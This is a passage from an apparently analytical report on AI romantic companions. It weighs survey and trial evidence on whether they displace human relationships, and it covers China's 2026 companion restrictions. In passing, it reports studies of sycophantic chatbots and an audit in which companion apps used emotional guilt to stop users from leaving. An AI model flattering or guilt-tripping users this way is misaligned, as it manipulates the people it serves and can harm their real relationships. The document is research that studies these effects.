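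Comparable surveys for East Asia seem to be lacking, although AI romance is highly visible there. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported 660 million users for the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice and 70 million views for social media posts about human–AI love. Neither number shows how many people have an AI partner, because most people who try a chatbot may never flirt with it, and one enthusiast can view hundreds of posts.

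### Age, sex and relationship status

Romantic use is more common among younger adults and among men. Rainie and Husser's figures imply that about 3.3% of men and 1.4% of women who use the internet had used AI for romantic chat. The gap is proportionally narrower in Willoughby and colleagues' survey, where nearly 18% of partnered men and about 13% of partnered women often chatted with a romantic AI companion.

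Online communities can give the impression that women use AI partners more than men do. The Reddit community "My Boyfriend is AI" has more than 27,000 members, who can be of any gender, while researchers found only one post in its counterpart for AI girlfriends. On rednote, a Chinese platform where many users discuss AI partners, about 70% of users are women. Men may use companions more but talk about them less in public, which would leave them under-represented in studies that recruit from these communities.

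It is unclear whether people who use AI for romance tend to be less sociable. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 10% of those with low sociability and 9% of those with high sociability had used AI for romantic chat. The gap was much wider for using AI for company when lonely, at 29% and 15% respectively. The 2025 Wheatley survey, however, found more loneliness among people who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes. Over half of the men who did so reported high levels of loneliness, almost double the rate among other men.

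The share of romantic users who are single is less clear. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* suggests that people with partners may be just as likely as others to use romantic companions, or even more so, but its 2026 survey included no single people for comparison. In that survey, 17% of married people were frequent users, compared with 13% of those who were dating. If many users already have partners, a count of users overstates how many people companions could be keeping out of the dating market.

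### Unstable relationships and AI use

Willoughby and colleagues compared the most engaged users, the 9% who often both chatted and role-played with a romantic companion, with everyone else. After controls for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, the engaged users had a 28% chance of reporting a highly stable relationship, against 42% for the others. Their report calls this a 46% lower likelihood, but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The probability was about a third lower.

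The same numbers could appear even if companions had no effect on relationships. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people with partners has 400 in stable relationships and 600 in shaky ones. If 6% of the first group and 11% of the second become heavy users, there are 24 heavy users in stable relationships and 66 in shaky ones, together 9% of the sample. Only 27% of the heavy users then have a stable relationship, compared with 41% of the rest of the sample, entirely because people in shaky relationships were more likely to start.

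In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, one woman turned to an AI companion when her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. Another said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A survey taken at one point in time would record both women as companion users in troubled relationships, without showing whether the trouble or the companion use came first.

Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect is unclear, although they write in one heading that companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships". Some of their other results don't suggest harm. Engaged users were more likely to report a highly satisfying relationship (57% against 49%), mainly because they were happier with physical intimacy, and they reported slightly more sex with their partners. They also watched more pornography, so a stronger interest in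 sex may explain both their companion use and the extra sex.

### What users say about human partners

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, used a language model to sort 1,506 of the Reddit community's top-ranked posts. Only 1.1% of them (about 17 posts) described an AI companion as having replaced a human relationship, and 0.1% (one or two posts) described using it as practice for one. Another 4.3% mentioned avoiding real relationships.

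These figures are far lower than those found when people are asked about the subject in a survey. In Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 54% of users said they turned to companions to replace particular human relationships, which could include friendships. But 68% said companions enhanced their human relationships, so at least 22% must have agreed with both. On Reddit, a post counted only if its writer mentioned the issue, so the 1.1% would not include someone who had given up dating two years earlier but posted only a picture of her AI boyfriend.

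The same problem affects the finding that 72.1% of the community's users were single, because many posts say nothing about a spouse. Top-ranked posts also reflect what members like to read, and the forum exists to support AI relationships. When the researchers repeated the sorting with a second language model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately.

The posts are more useful for showing how these relationships begin. About 10% described a bond that developed by accident while the person was using AI for something else, and 6.5% described looking for a companion on purpose. ChatGPT came up in 36.7% of cases and Replika in 1.6%, so surveys that ask only about companion apps will miss many people. Accidental users also matter for the question of selection, because they hadn't necessarily given up on dating before the relationship began.

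Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had started a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also completed a diary, choosing screenshots of important moments from their past chats. Several described the kind of practice that would make AI a complement to dating. One woman called her companion a "trial run" and said its encouragement helped her make friends when she started college. A man whose previous girlfriend had been controlling thought his companion had made him a better boyfriend for the future.

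Others became choosier, as the search model would predict if companions raise people's reservation value. Some of their new standards seem healthy, such as wanting a partner who listens or avoiding possessive men, but some would be hard for any human to meet. One man wished for a more obedient partner, and another compared the women he talked to with Grok, which he considered a perfect model.

Less interest in romance doesn't always mean less interest in marriage. A 20-year-old woman said her AI companion was so close to her ideal that she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even one without love. Two participants stopped needing their companions once they had finished exams or recovered from a break-up, but five of the seven who broke up with their AI partner went back.

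Pang and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI, and concluded that a companion amplifies its user's existing emotional state. Someone who is recovering may gain confidence from it, while someone who is withdrawing from other people may withdraw further. The interviews can't test this idea because nobody measured the participants' state of mind before their AI relationships began. The sample also included no one who had tried AI romance and lost interest.

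Interviews like these can show that something happens and suggest how, but they provide little evidence of how often. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants thought their companion might cross into their physical life or an afterlife. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of young people with AI partners, the true share could be from about 7% to 52%, and something that none of them mentioned could still be true of 17% of such people. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through Reddit, rednote and Discord communities and contacted people who had already spoken publicly about their AI relationships.

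*Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) reports that 341 of its 899 participants (38%) had a past or present romance with an AI. The paper presents this as evidence that such relationships are spreading through the broader population, but its samples were for developing a psychological questionnaire and are a poor guide to the population. Verasight's figure for all American adults was 6.4%, even though its question also covered emotional connections that weren't romantic.

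### A range for regular use

A reasonable estimate is that 2% to 10% of Americans aged 20 to 39 use AI for romance at least once a month. The lower end takes Rainie and Husser's figure of just under 4% over six months and assumes that about half of those people do so every month. The upper end takes Gallup's figure of 10% for ages 18 to 28 and assumes that people in their thirties are no more likely to use AI this way.

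This range excludes the 15% from Willoughby and colleagues because "often" has no fixed meaning and their sample covers only people with partners. A figure near 5% is more plausible than either end of the range, since only 6% to 7% of adults under 50 told Pew Research Center they ever use chatbots for any kind of companionship. About 90 million Americans are aged 20 to 39, so the full range is roughly 2 to 9 million regular users, including an unknown number who already have a partner.

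## Whether AI use crowds out other people

Selection is a problem in most surveys of people with AI companions. Several teams have avoided it by randomly assigning people to use AI or not, or to use different kinds of AI, and comparing the groups. Another team surveyed the same users twice, about a year apart. The teams measured outcomes such as loneliness, contact with other people and satisfaction with that contact. None counted dates or new couples, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether AI use makes people search less for a partner.

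### Taking AI away from regular users

The strongest evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from a study of people who mostly used it for work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid about half, chosen at random, to stop using AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses.

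Giving up AI for two weeks lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people in the sample differ from one another) and raised in-person interactions by 0.18. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the middle of the group would move to about the 46th percentile for loneliness and the 57th for in-person interactions. The paper doesn't give the second effect as a number of people, but if the number of people participants saw each day had a standard deviation of five, the effect would be just under one extra person a day.

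People who gave up AI spent more time socialising, but the average difference over the two weeks, 0.13 standard deviations, could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling the difference significant. The gap did widen significantly from day to day. Working time didn't change.

Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, they mentioned this kind of help in about 8% of answers and seeking more contact in 19%, and they reported little or no change in 42%. AI can therefore displace some human contact even among people who don't want an artificial friend.

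Dropouts could explain part of the result. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, perhaps because the first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. If the extra dropouts in the one-day group had busy social lives, the people who remained would make that group look lonelier than it was. But the extra dropouts could produce the whole effect on loneliness only if they were about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, by a rough calculation. A gap that large seems unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropouts. Also, 19% of the people who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which probably makes the estimates too low.

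Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported using AI less than the other group, although the ChatGPT records some of them shared show no significant difference.

### Giving people a chatbot

Researchers who gave people a chatbot, instead of taking one away, have mostly found little change. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, 155 people had finished, and the two groups did not differ significantly on average in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire on topics such as belonging and enjoying time with others) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

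The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The largest effect in the ChatGPT experiment was less than half that size, so the two results don't conflict.

The one difference was that the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and again after two, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 among the word-game players. The gap had disappeared by day 21. If Replika had satisfied the need for company, this wish should have weakened. But the questions were about what people wanted or needed "right now", so a high score could mean either that someone was keen to see friends or that they felt left alone.

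Loneliness is one reason people look for a partner, so how long a chatbot relieves it matters for dating. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief didn't build up over a week of daily use. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. If the relief is that temporary, many users will still want human company the next day.

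A companion can also help people feel part of a group. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students who received a companion designed to improve well-being felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who received nothing.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Neither variation had a significant effect on loneliness or on socialising with real people. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported small differences between the groups.

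People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up socialising less, even after the researchers allowed for how much they had socialised at the start. Chatbot use could have displaced time with other people, but the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people for that reason.

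The trial's random assignment allows a better test. People assigned to an expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, while those assigned to text used it for 4.4. If longer use reduced socialising, the voice group should have socialised less, but Fang and colleagues found no significant difference. The test is weak, though, because about two extra minutes a day would hardly affect anyone's social life.

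### Warm and flattering chatbots

Companies decide how affectionate their chatbots are, so it matters whether warmer ones draw people away from each other. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the same AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers created them with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour by a chosen amount.

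Warmth made almost no difference to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect was an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10), so the trial rules out all but a tiny harm from warmth at that level of use.

The warm versions increased people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, even as the novelty wore off. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people want something more while enjoying it less. Greater interest in AI companionship might eventually affect how much people see each other, but a four-week trial is too short to show it.

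Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery instead of warmth in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that agreed with them and others with one that stayed neutral. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but the flattered group was slightly less satisfied with that time, giving it an average rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is the same as if about one person in five had given a rating one point lower.

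Participants saw other people as often as before but seem to have judged them by a higher standard. In search theory terms, this looks more like a rise in the reservation value (the least someone will accept in a match) than a fall in the number of people met. The flattered group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically explained part of the fall in satisfaction.

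A separate experiment with 592 people had similar results. After one flattering conversation, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. The effect was weaker for romantic partners than for friends and relatives, so it may not fully apply to dating. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics where flattery could do the most harm, such as ending a friendship, so everyday conversations might have less effect.

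Experiments in which people only imagine using a chatbot are much weaker evidence. Shaphali Gupta and colleagues asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Students who read about a very empathetic friend expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In a second experiment with 350 students, the pattern was stronger when they imagined the friend appearing in their own room through augmented reality. Petrova (2026) describes both experiments under the headline *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. That headline goes far beyond the results, because the students only predicted how they would feel and nobody measured their actual friendships.

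### A year with Character.AI

Short trials can't show the effects of keeping a companion for years. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional and user-made characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them for company, or confided in them more spent less time with others in person (coefficients from −0.14 to −0.17, depending on the measure).

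A coefficient of −0.17 means that someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time than average with other people. Differences in use therefore account for at most about 3% of the variation in time spent with people. Being male had a larger coefficient, −0.22.

This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the year between the surveys suggests. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Heavy users may have been spending less time with others before they started using the app.

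The panel also lost 63% of its members, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for such differences, but could do so only where they had measured them.

The survey contains little information about romance, because only 3.6% of the 331 people still using chatbots, or about 12 people, described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. Another 108 people, about a quarter of those who returned to the survey, had stopped using chatbots. If AI romances end as often as other chatbot use, some people who put off dating because of one will be looking for a partner again within a year or so.

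### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Length | Amount of AI use | Result for social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI and one day without it | 2 weeks | At least 15 minutes a day beforehand | Less loneliness and more in-person contact without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | No significant average effect |
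| Fang and colleagues | Text and voice; three kinds of conversation | 4 weeks | About 5 minutes a day | No significant difference between groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold chatbots | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | No significant difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering and neutral chatbots | 3 weeks | 12 conversations | Same time with people, slightly less satisfaction |
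| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier and lighter users (not random) | About a year | Roughly half an hour a day at the start | Less time with people among heavier users |

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. If every chatbot, warm or cold, reduced its user's time with other people by an hour a week, a trial comparing warm chatbots with cold ones would find no difference. The trials of voice, warmth and flattery therefore can't show whether using AI at all crowds out other people. De Freitas makes a similar criticism of the strongest trial and the strongest panel study on the subject, neither of which had a comparison group without AI. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the questions about time with others and satisfaction were in the weekly surveys.

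Participants in most of the trials also used AI very little. The average participant in the four-week ChatGPT trial used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening reaches that total on the third day. Five minutes a day can't take up much time that people would have spent with each other, so any effect in these trials would have to come from a change in attitudes.

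Taking AI away from established users isn't just the reverse of giving it to new ones, because a new user still has the habit of asking other people for things, while someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have lost it. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had their accounts for longer, but their usual daily use made no difference. This suggests that habits matter more than the time people spend using AI. But a two-week break is unusual in itself. If AI disappeared for good, people might soon look up recipes on a search engine instead of calling their mothers.

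Expectations are another possible cause. People who give up AI for two weeks know they have done so and may expect a break from technology to improve their social lives. If they are asked every day whom they have seen, some will try harder to see people, and others will remember more contact than they had. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, but people would expect less from one day than from fourteen.

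Participants in the warmth and flattery trials didn't know which version of the chatbot they had, so their expectations are less likely to have distorted the results. But comparing versions can't show the overall effect of using AI. That requires a comparison with people who have no chatbot, and expectations could more easily distort those results because participants would know which group they were in.

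### From time with people to partners

The evidence on home broadband suggests that AI use could reduce time with other people without reducing partnering. Much depends on which people users see less of. Suppose a single woman spends ten hours a week in company, nine with relatives, close friends and colleagues and one at a climbing club where she meets new people. Her chances of meeting a partner may hardly change if AI replaces one of the nine hours, but they could fall a great deal if it replaces the hour at the club. A survey of total time spent with other people would show the same 10% drop in both cases.

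Some of the contact that people regained after giving up ChatGPT was with relatives and colleagues, which suggests that much of it was with people they already knew. That contact could still help people find partners, because some couples meet through friends or at work. A man who asks a colleague for help instead of a chatbot is a little more likely to hear about her party, though few such conversations will lead to a relationship.

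Romantic users may also differ from the people in these studies. De Freitas suggests that a companion could replace a partner by making its user feel responsible for it. All five companion platforms in one audit used emotional pressure when people tried to leave a conversation, such as messages in which the companion seemed hurt. A user who feels guilty about leaving may give the companion some of the care they would otherwise have given a person, but researchers haven't yet tested this prediction.

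No published study seems to have measured whether AI use changes how many people start dating, move in together or marry. The existing trials were too short to measure this. About 315 of the 981 people in the four-week ChatGPT trial were single. If 16% of single people find a partner each year, as in the earlier example, about four of them would have found one during the trial, too few to compare across its nine groups.

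The Character.AI survey lasted long enough to detect new relationships, and Zhang and colleagues recorded whether people were single or in a relationship. But they used the answer only as a control variable and don't report how many single users had found a partner a year later. Single people were more likely to return for the follow-up, so the higher share of single people among those who returned (52%, compared with 41% in the full sample) isn't evidence that companions broke up couples.

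Even if the researchers had counted new relationships in this panel, a comparison between heavier and lighter users would have been imprecise. About 228 of the people who returned were single. If the researchers had split them in half by use and 16% of each half had found a partner, the margin of error on the difference would have been about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The researchers might therefore have missed an effect even if companions had halved the chance of finding a partner.

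## China's 2026 restrictions on AI companions

In June and July 2026, three of China's largest technology companies withdrew features that people had used to create AI partners, as new government rules on humanlike chatbots were taking effect. This was a rare case in which many people lost their AI companions but could still use the chatbots for other purposes.

### What the rules forbid

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the rules on 10 April. The rules took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also provide sustained emotional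 interaction in this way.

| | Adults | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Other humanlike companions | Not forbidden | Not forbidden, but children under 14 need a parent's consent |
| Pornographic content | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Flattery that causes dependence and damages real relationships | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Limits on time | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use | The same reminder, plus optional limits in a special mode for minors |

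Companies also may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them if they show signs of dependence. They also may not try to stop users from leaving a conversation.

If a user becomes extremely upset, the chatbot has to respond with calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies therefore have to collect those contact details and the user's age at registration.

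A company must assess the safety of a companion service when it launches one, and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must send the results to the provincial regulator. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), even when a user has come to harm, which is little for a large company. The regulator can also shut down a service, which is a much bigger threat.

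### Why "ban" is the wrong word

Several headlines overstated the restrictions. Curl (2026), in *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners*, described a general ban on companions, but adults in China may still have an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) correctly limits the ban to minors, but it describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for people who seem addicted, when it applies to everyone.

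The rules still make it risky to sell AI romance to adults. They don't define how much flattery is too much, or how a company would know that a user's real relationships had suffered. A company with hundreds of millions of users and a small companion feature might reasonably decide the feature isn't worth the trouble. Sexual chat was risky even before these rules. In 2023 the Chinese developer MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores over pornographic content, and its product manager said 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions.

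### What the companies removed

Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. In July, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the "agents" on their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. An agent was a version of the chatbot with a fixed name, personality and style of speech, which users could design themselves. Many agents were tutors or assistants, but people also used them as friends and lovers.

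*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen and Doubao both gave users notice before closing their agents. Qwen said on 4 July that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and all others on 15 July, after which users would lose access to their old conversations. Doubao said on 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Its users had until 15 October to save their data and could move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app built around AI characters. The closures were therefore much less complete than Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) implied in its headline, "Beijing deletes their AI boyfriends overnight".

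Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost an AI romantic partner. Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), but some users had made several, and no newer count has appeared. Doubao's monthly users rose from 26 million to 382 million by June 2026, so the 2024 count is a poor guide to use just before the closure.

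### How users reacted

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press, in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), that she cried for days and felt as if her parents had forced them apart. Other users deleted the apps in protest or urged people to phone the authorities and companies to complain. Some tried to rebuild their partners by uploading old chats to another app.

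A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that she had modelled her Doubao agent on an ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and had exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The agent made her cling harder to the past, and she came to value it more than her real memories of him. Such an attachment could delay the search for a new partner. She continued the habit after losing the agent, moving her data to Maoxiang and then paying for another copy of her ex on a different platform.

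Another user, a 24-year-old postgraduate, at one point talked to her agent for more than five hours a day, and said it had taught her that she was "a worthy person". A companion like this might make someone more willing to date. These interviews show how strongly some people felt, but reporters look for users who are upset, so someone who didn't mind and went on a date instead is less likely to appear in a news story.

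### Was the aim to raise the birth rate?

When the regulator announced the rules, an official said they were meant to support the healthy development of humanlike AI while protecting national security and the public interest. The official also raised concerns about minors' mental health, data security and bias, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The text of the rules doesn't mention marriage rates or births. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had warned in April about harm to users' mental health and real-life relationships.

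The link to births comes mainly from outside analysts and users. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that officials dislike the idea of many people having relationships with chatbots "that could take them out of the marriage market". Fox Business repeated his remarks in *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026). Sheehan imagined a future in which 15 million Chinese women have a chatbot as a partner and therefore no children, though the number was not an estimate. He said officials also worry about addiction and dependence.

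Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that the government bans any app that keeps women from giving birth. Many Chinese users share this suspicion. The full headline of Dupré (2026), *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, states as fact that the crackdown is happening "because not enough babies are being born".

Sheehan's reading is plausible. The Chinese government is openly trying to raise marriages and births, and a rule against damaging users' real relationships would fit that aim. The rule would fit a worry about users' dependence equally well. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, cites the psychological harm already seen among American users as a reason for Beijing to act. The rules also encourage companies to develop companions for elderly people. If the main aim had been more marriages, the obvious step would have been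 to ban virtual partners for adults, but the regulator banned them only for minors, who are too young to marry.

The motive behind China's restrictions matters less than public commentators suggest. Even if Chinese officials believe that AI companions reduce births, as far as is known they have no better evidence than what has been published.

### Marriages and births in China

In 2025, 6.765 million couples married in China, 10.8% more than in 2024, according to official figures in Global Times' *China records 6.77 million marriage registrations in 2025* (2026). Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026), however, puts the total for January to September 2026 at 4.65 million. Compared with a year earlier, marriages fell by 6% in the first quarter, 9% in the second and 15% in the third.

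Marriages were already falling before the rules took effect, two weeks into the third quarter, and most couples who registered in August or September would have met long before July. The faster fall that quarter therefore doesn't mean that the rules backfired. The comparison with 2025 also exaggerates the change. Since May 2025, couples have been able to register anywhere in the country instead of returning to the place of their official household registration, and the third quarter of 2025 was the first full quarter under this system.

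Demographers had other reasons to expect the 2025 rise to be temporary. Zhao's *China's marriages rise for first time in years, but demographic decline persists* reports that they also credited local incentives and an auspicious lunar year, for which many couples had postponed their weddings. Zhao's figures imply about 4.75 million marriages in the first nine months of 2024, so the 2026 total is only about 2% below the level before the rebound. Caixin's *推行全国通办，发放结婚奖励，结婚登记量为何仍下降？* (2026) says the longer-term decline is probably due to fewer people of marrying age, later first marriages, and young people's working and living conditions.

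China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, to 1.405 billion, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026). *China's Rising Marriage Rate Inspires Hope* reports that the birth rate reached a record low that year despite the extra weddings. Births tend to follow marriages with a delay, so weddings can rise while births fall. Yi Fuxian, who studies China's population, expects just over 8 million births in 2026, after the good year for weddings, and just over 7 million in 2027, according to Easy Mandarin News' *Fewer People Are Getting Married in China* (2026). If he is right, births will fall sharply in the first full year after the rules, for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

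### How to test the effect of the rules

National totals can't show the effect of the closures, but comparing groups of people might. The closures resemble a good natural experiment in one way, because companies removed the agents on fixed dates, regardless of whether any particular user was about to start dating. But they removed them across the whole country at once, so no province can serve as a comparison.

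Researchers could instead compare heavy users with light users before and after July 2026. The two groups probably differed to begin with, so researchers would measure whether the gap between them changed. A better comparison might be between single people who relied on Qwen agents and similar people who relied on a companion app that stayed open. Both groups had chosen to use a companion, which removes part of the selection problem. Qwen suits this comparison better than Doubao because its users had less time to prepare and no official app to move their characters to.

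Suppose researchers follow 10,000 single people in each group. In the spring, 20% of the Qwen group and 22% of the other group go on a first date. In the autumn, the figures are 25% and 24%. Dating rises by 5 percentage points in the Qwen group, which lost its companions, and by 2 points in the other group, so the estimated effect of the loss is 3 points. The margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way, or less because the researchers follow the same people in both seasons.

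Dating could change within weeks of the rules taking effect. Marriages would take a year or more to respond, because people have to find a partner and get to know them. Births would take even longer. A woman who lost her AI companion in July 2026 might meet someone the following spring, marry in 2028 and have her first child in 2029. Even a baby conceived on the day the rules took effect would not be due until April 2027.

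Comparing cities would be cheaper, but it would almost certainly fail to detect an effect. Suppose 5% of single people in one city and 2% in another lost a companion, and half of those people switched to another app. If losing a companion without replacing it raised a person's chance of marrying by a tenth, marriages in the first city would rise by only 0.15% relative to the second. In a city with 100,000 marriages a year, that is 150 weddings. By comparison, the number of couples registering in Shanghai rose from around 90,000 to more than 125,000 in 2025. China Daily's *Marriage registrations surge in Shanghai following nationwide policy change* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the change in where people could register.

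Counting marriages by where the couple live would remove that distortion, but not the effect of local subsidies. Lin (2026) describes many of these subsidies in *前三季度全国结婚登记464.8万对*. Huangshi gives newlyweds 40,000 yuan towards a new home bought through a local scheme, and one village in Dongguan pays 3,888 yuan per couple, with a bonus for those who met at its matchmaking festival. If places with heavy companion use also introduced more generous subsidies, a rise in marriages there could be due to either the restrictions or the subsidies.

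### What could go wrong, and what would count as evidence

The biggest obstacle to comparing individuals is that users can switch apps. Operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen after the closures, according to Sixth Tone. If 80% of the Qwen group found a replacement within a month, a 10-point effect on those who didn't would average out to 2 points across the whole group. Leaving out the people who switched would make the comparison less reliable, because those who stayed away may have been the most ready to date. Researchers should keep everyone in the group and separately record how much time each person still spends with an AI companion.

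The apps that stayed open also had to follow the new rules. If reminders and less flattery changed how people used them, the comparison group would have been affected too. Someone who has just lost an AI partner of two years may also be grieving and not feel like dating for a while, so a study that stopped after three months could wrongly suggest that companions help people date.

Finally, only the companies know who used which agents and for how long. Without their records, researchers would have to rely on users' memories, and recruiting from online protest groups would over-represent the most attached users. The companies could invite a random sample of former users to take a survey, but they may not want to draw attention to what they removed.

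The claim that companions reduce partnering would gain strong support if people who lost them started dating more than the comparison group, and if more of them were married or living with someone two or three years later. This difference in dating would have to be absent in the months before July. The claim would be more convincing if the effect were larger among people who had used romantic agents than among those who had used tutors. If dating rose but the number of couples did not, companions would seem to take up time without keeping people single.

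A precise estimate close to zero would count against the claim if many users had gone without a companion, but it would be almost no evidence either way if nearly everyone had switched to another app. A lasting fall in dating would suggest that companions had been helping people find partners.

The Associated Press and Sixth Tone accounts of the aftermath rely on interviews and give no figures on dating. Researchers could still start now by asking former users whether they dated in the spring of 2026, before the closures, but those memories will become less reliable every month.

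## What can be forecast, with worked numbers

Multiplying the links of the claim together gives a rough forecast of how far AI companions would lower births:

*proportional fall in births = share of young adults in sustained AI intimacy × reduction in their chance of entering a union × share of births that occur in unions × (1 − recovery share)*

Good statistics exist for only one of these inputs, the share of births in unions. The other three are assumptions. The formula shows what follows from the assumptions and which matter most, but not whether they are right.

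### The inputs

Sustained AI intimacy means romantic or sexual use that lasts for years, at the ages when people usually form couples. Between 2% and 10% of Americans aged 20 to 39 probably use AI for romance every month, and many of them will stop, so sustained use by 10% would be an increase from today.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts what share of American adults would use AI for companionship at least once a day. The median forecast was 10% in 2027, 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040, up from 6% in July 2025. A quarter of the experts expected less than 16% in 2040, and another quarter expected more than 40%. Those who expected fast growth pointed to loneliness and to companions built into phones and glasses. Sceptics expected stigma, new regulation or a natural ceiling on use to limit growth.

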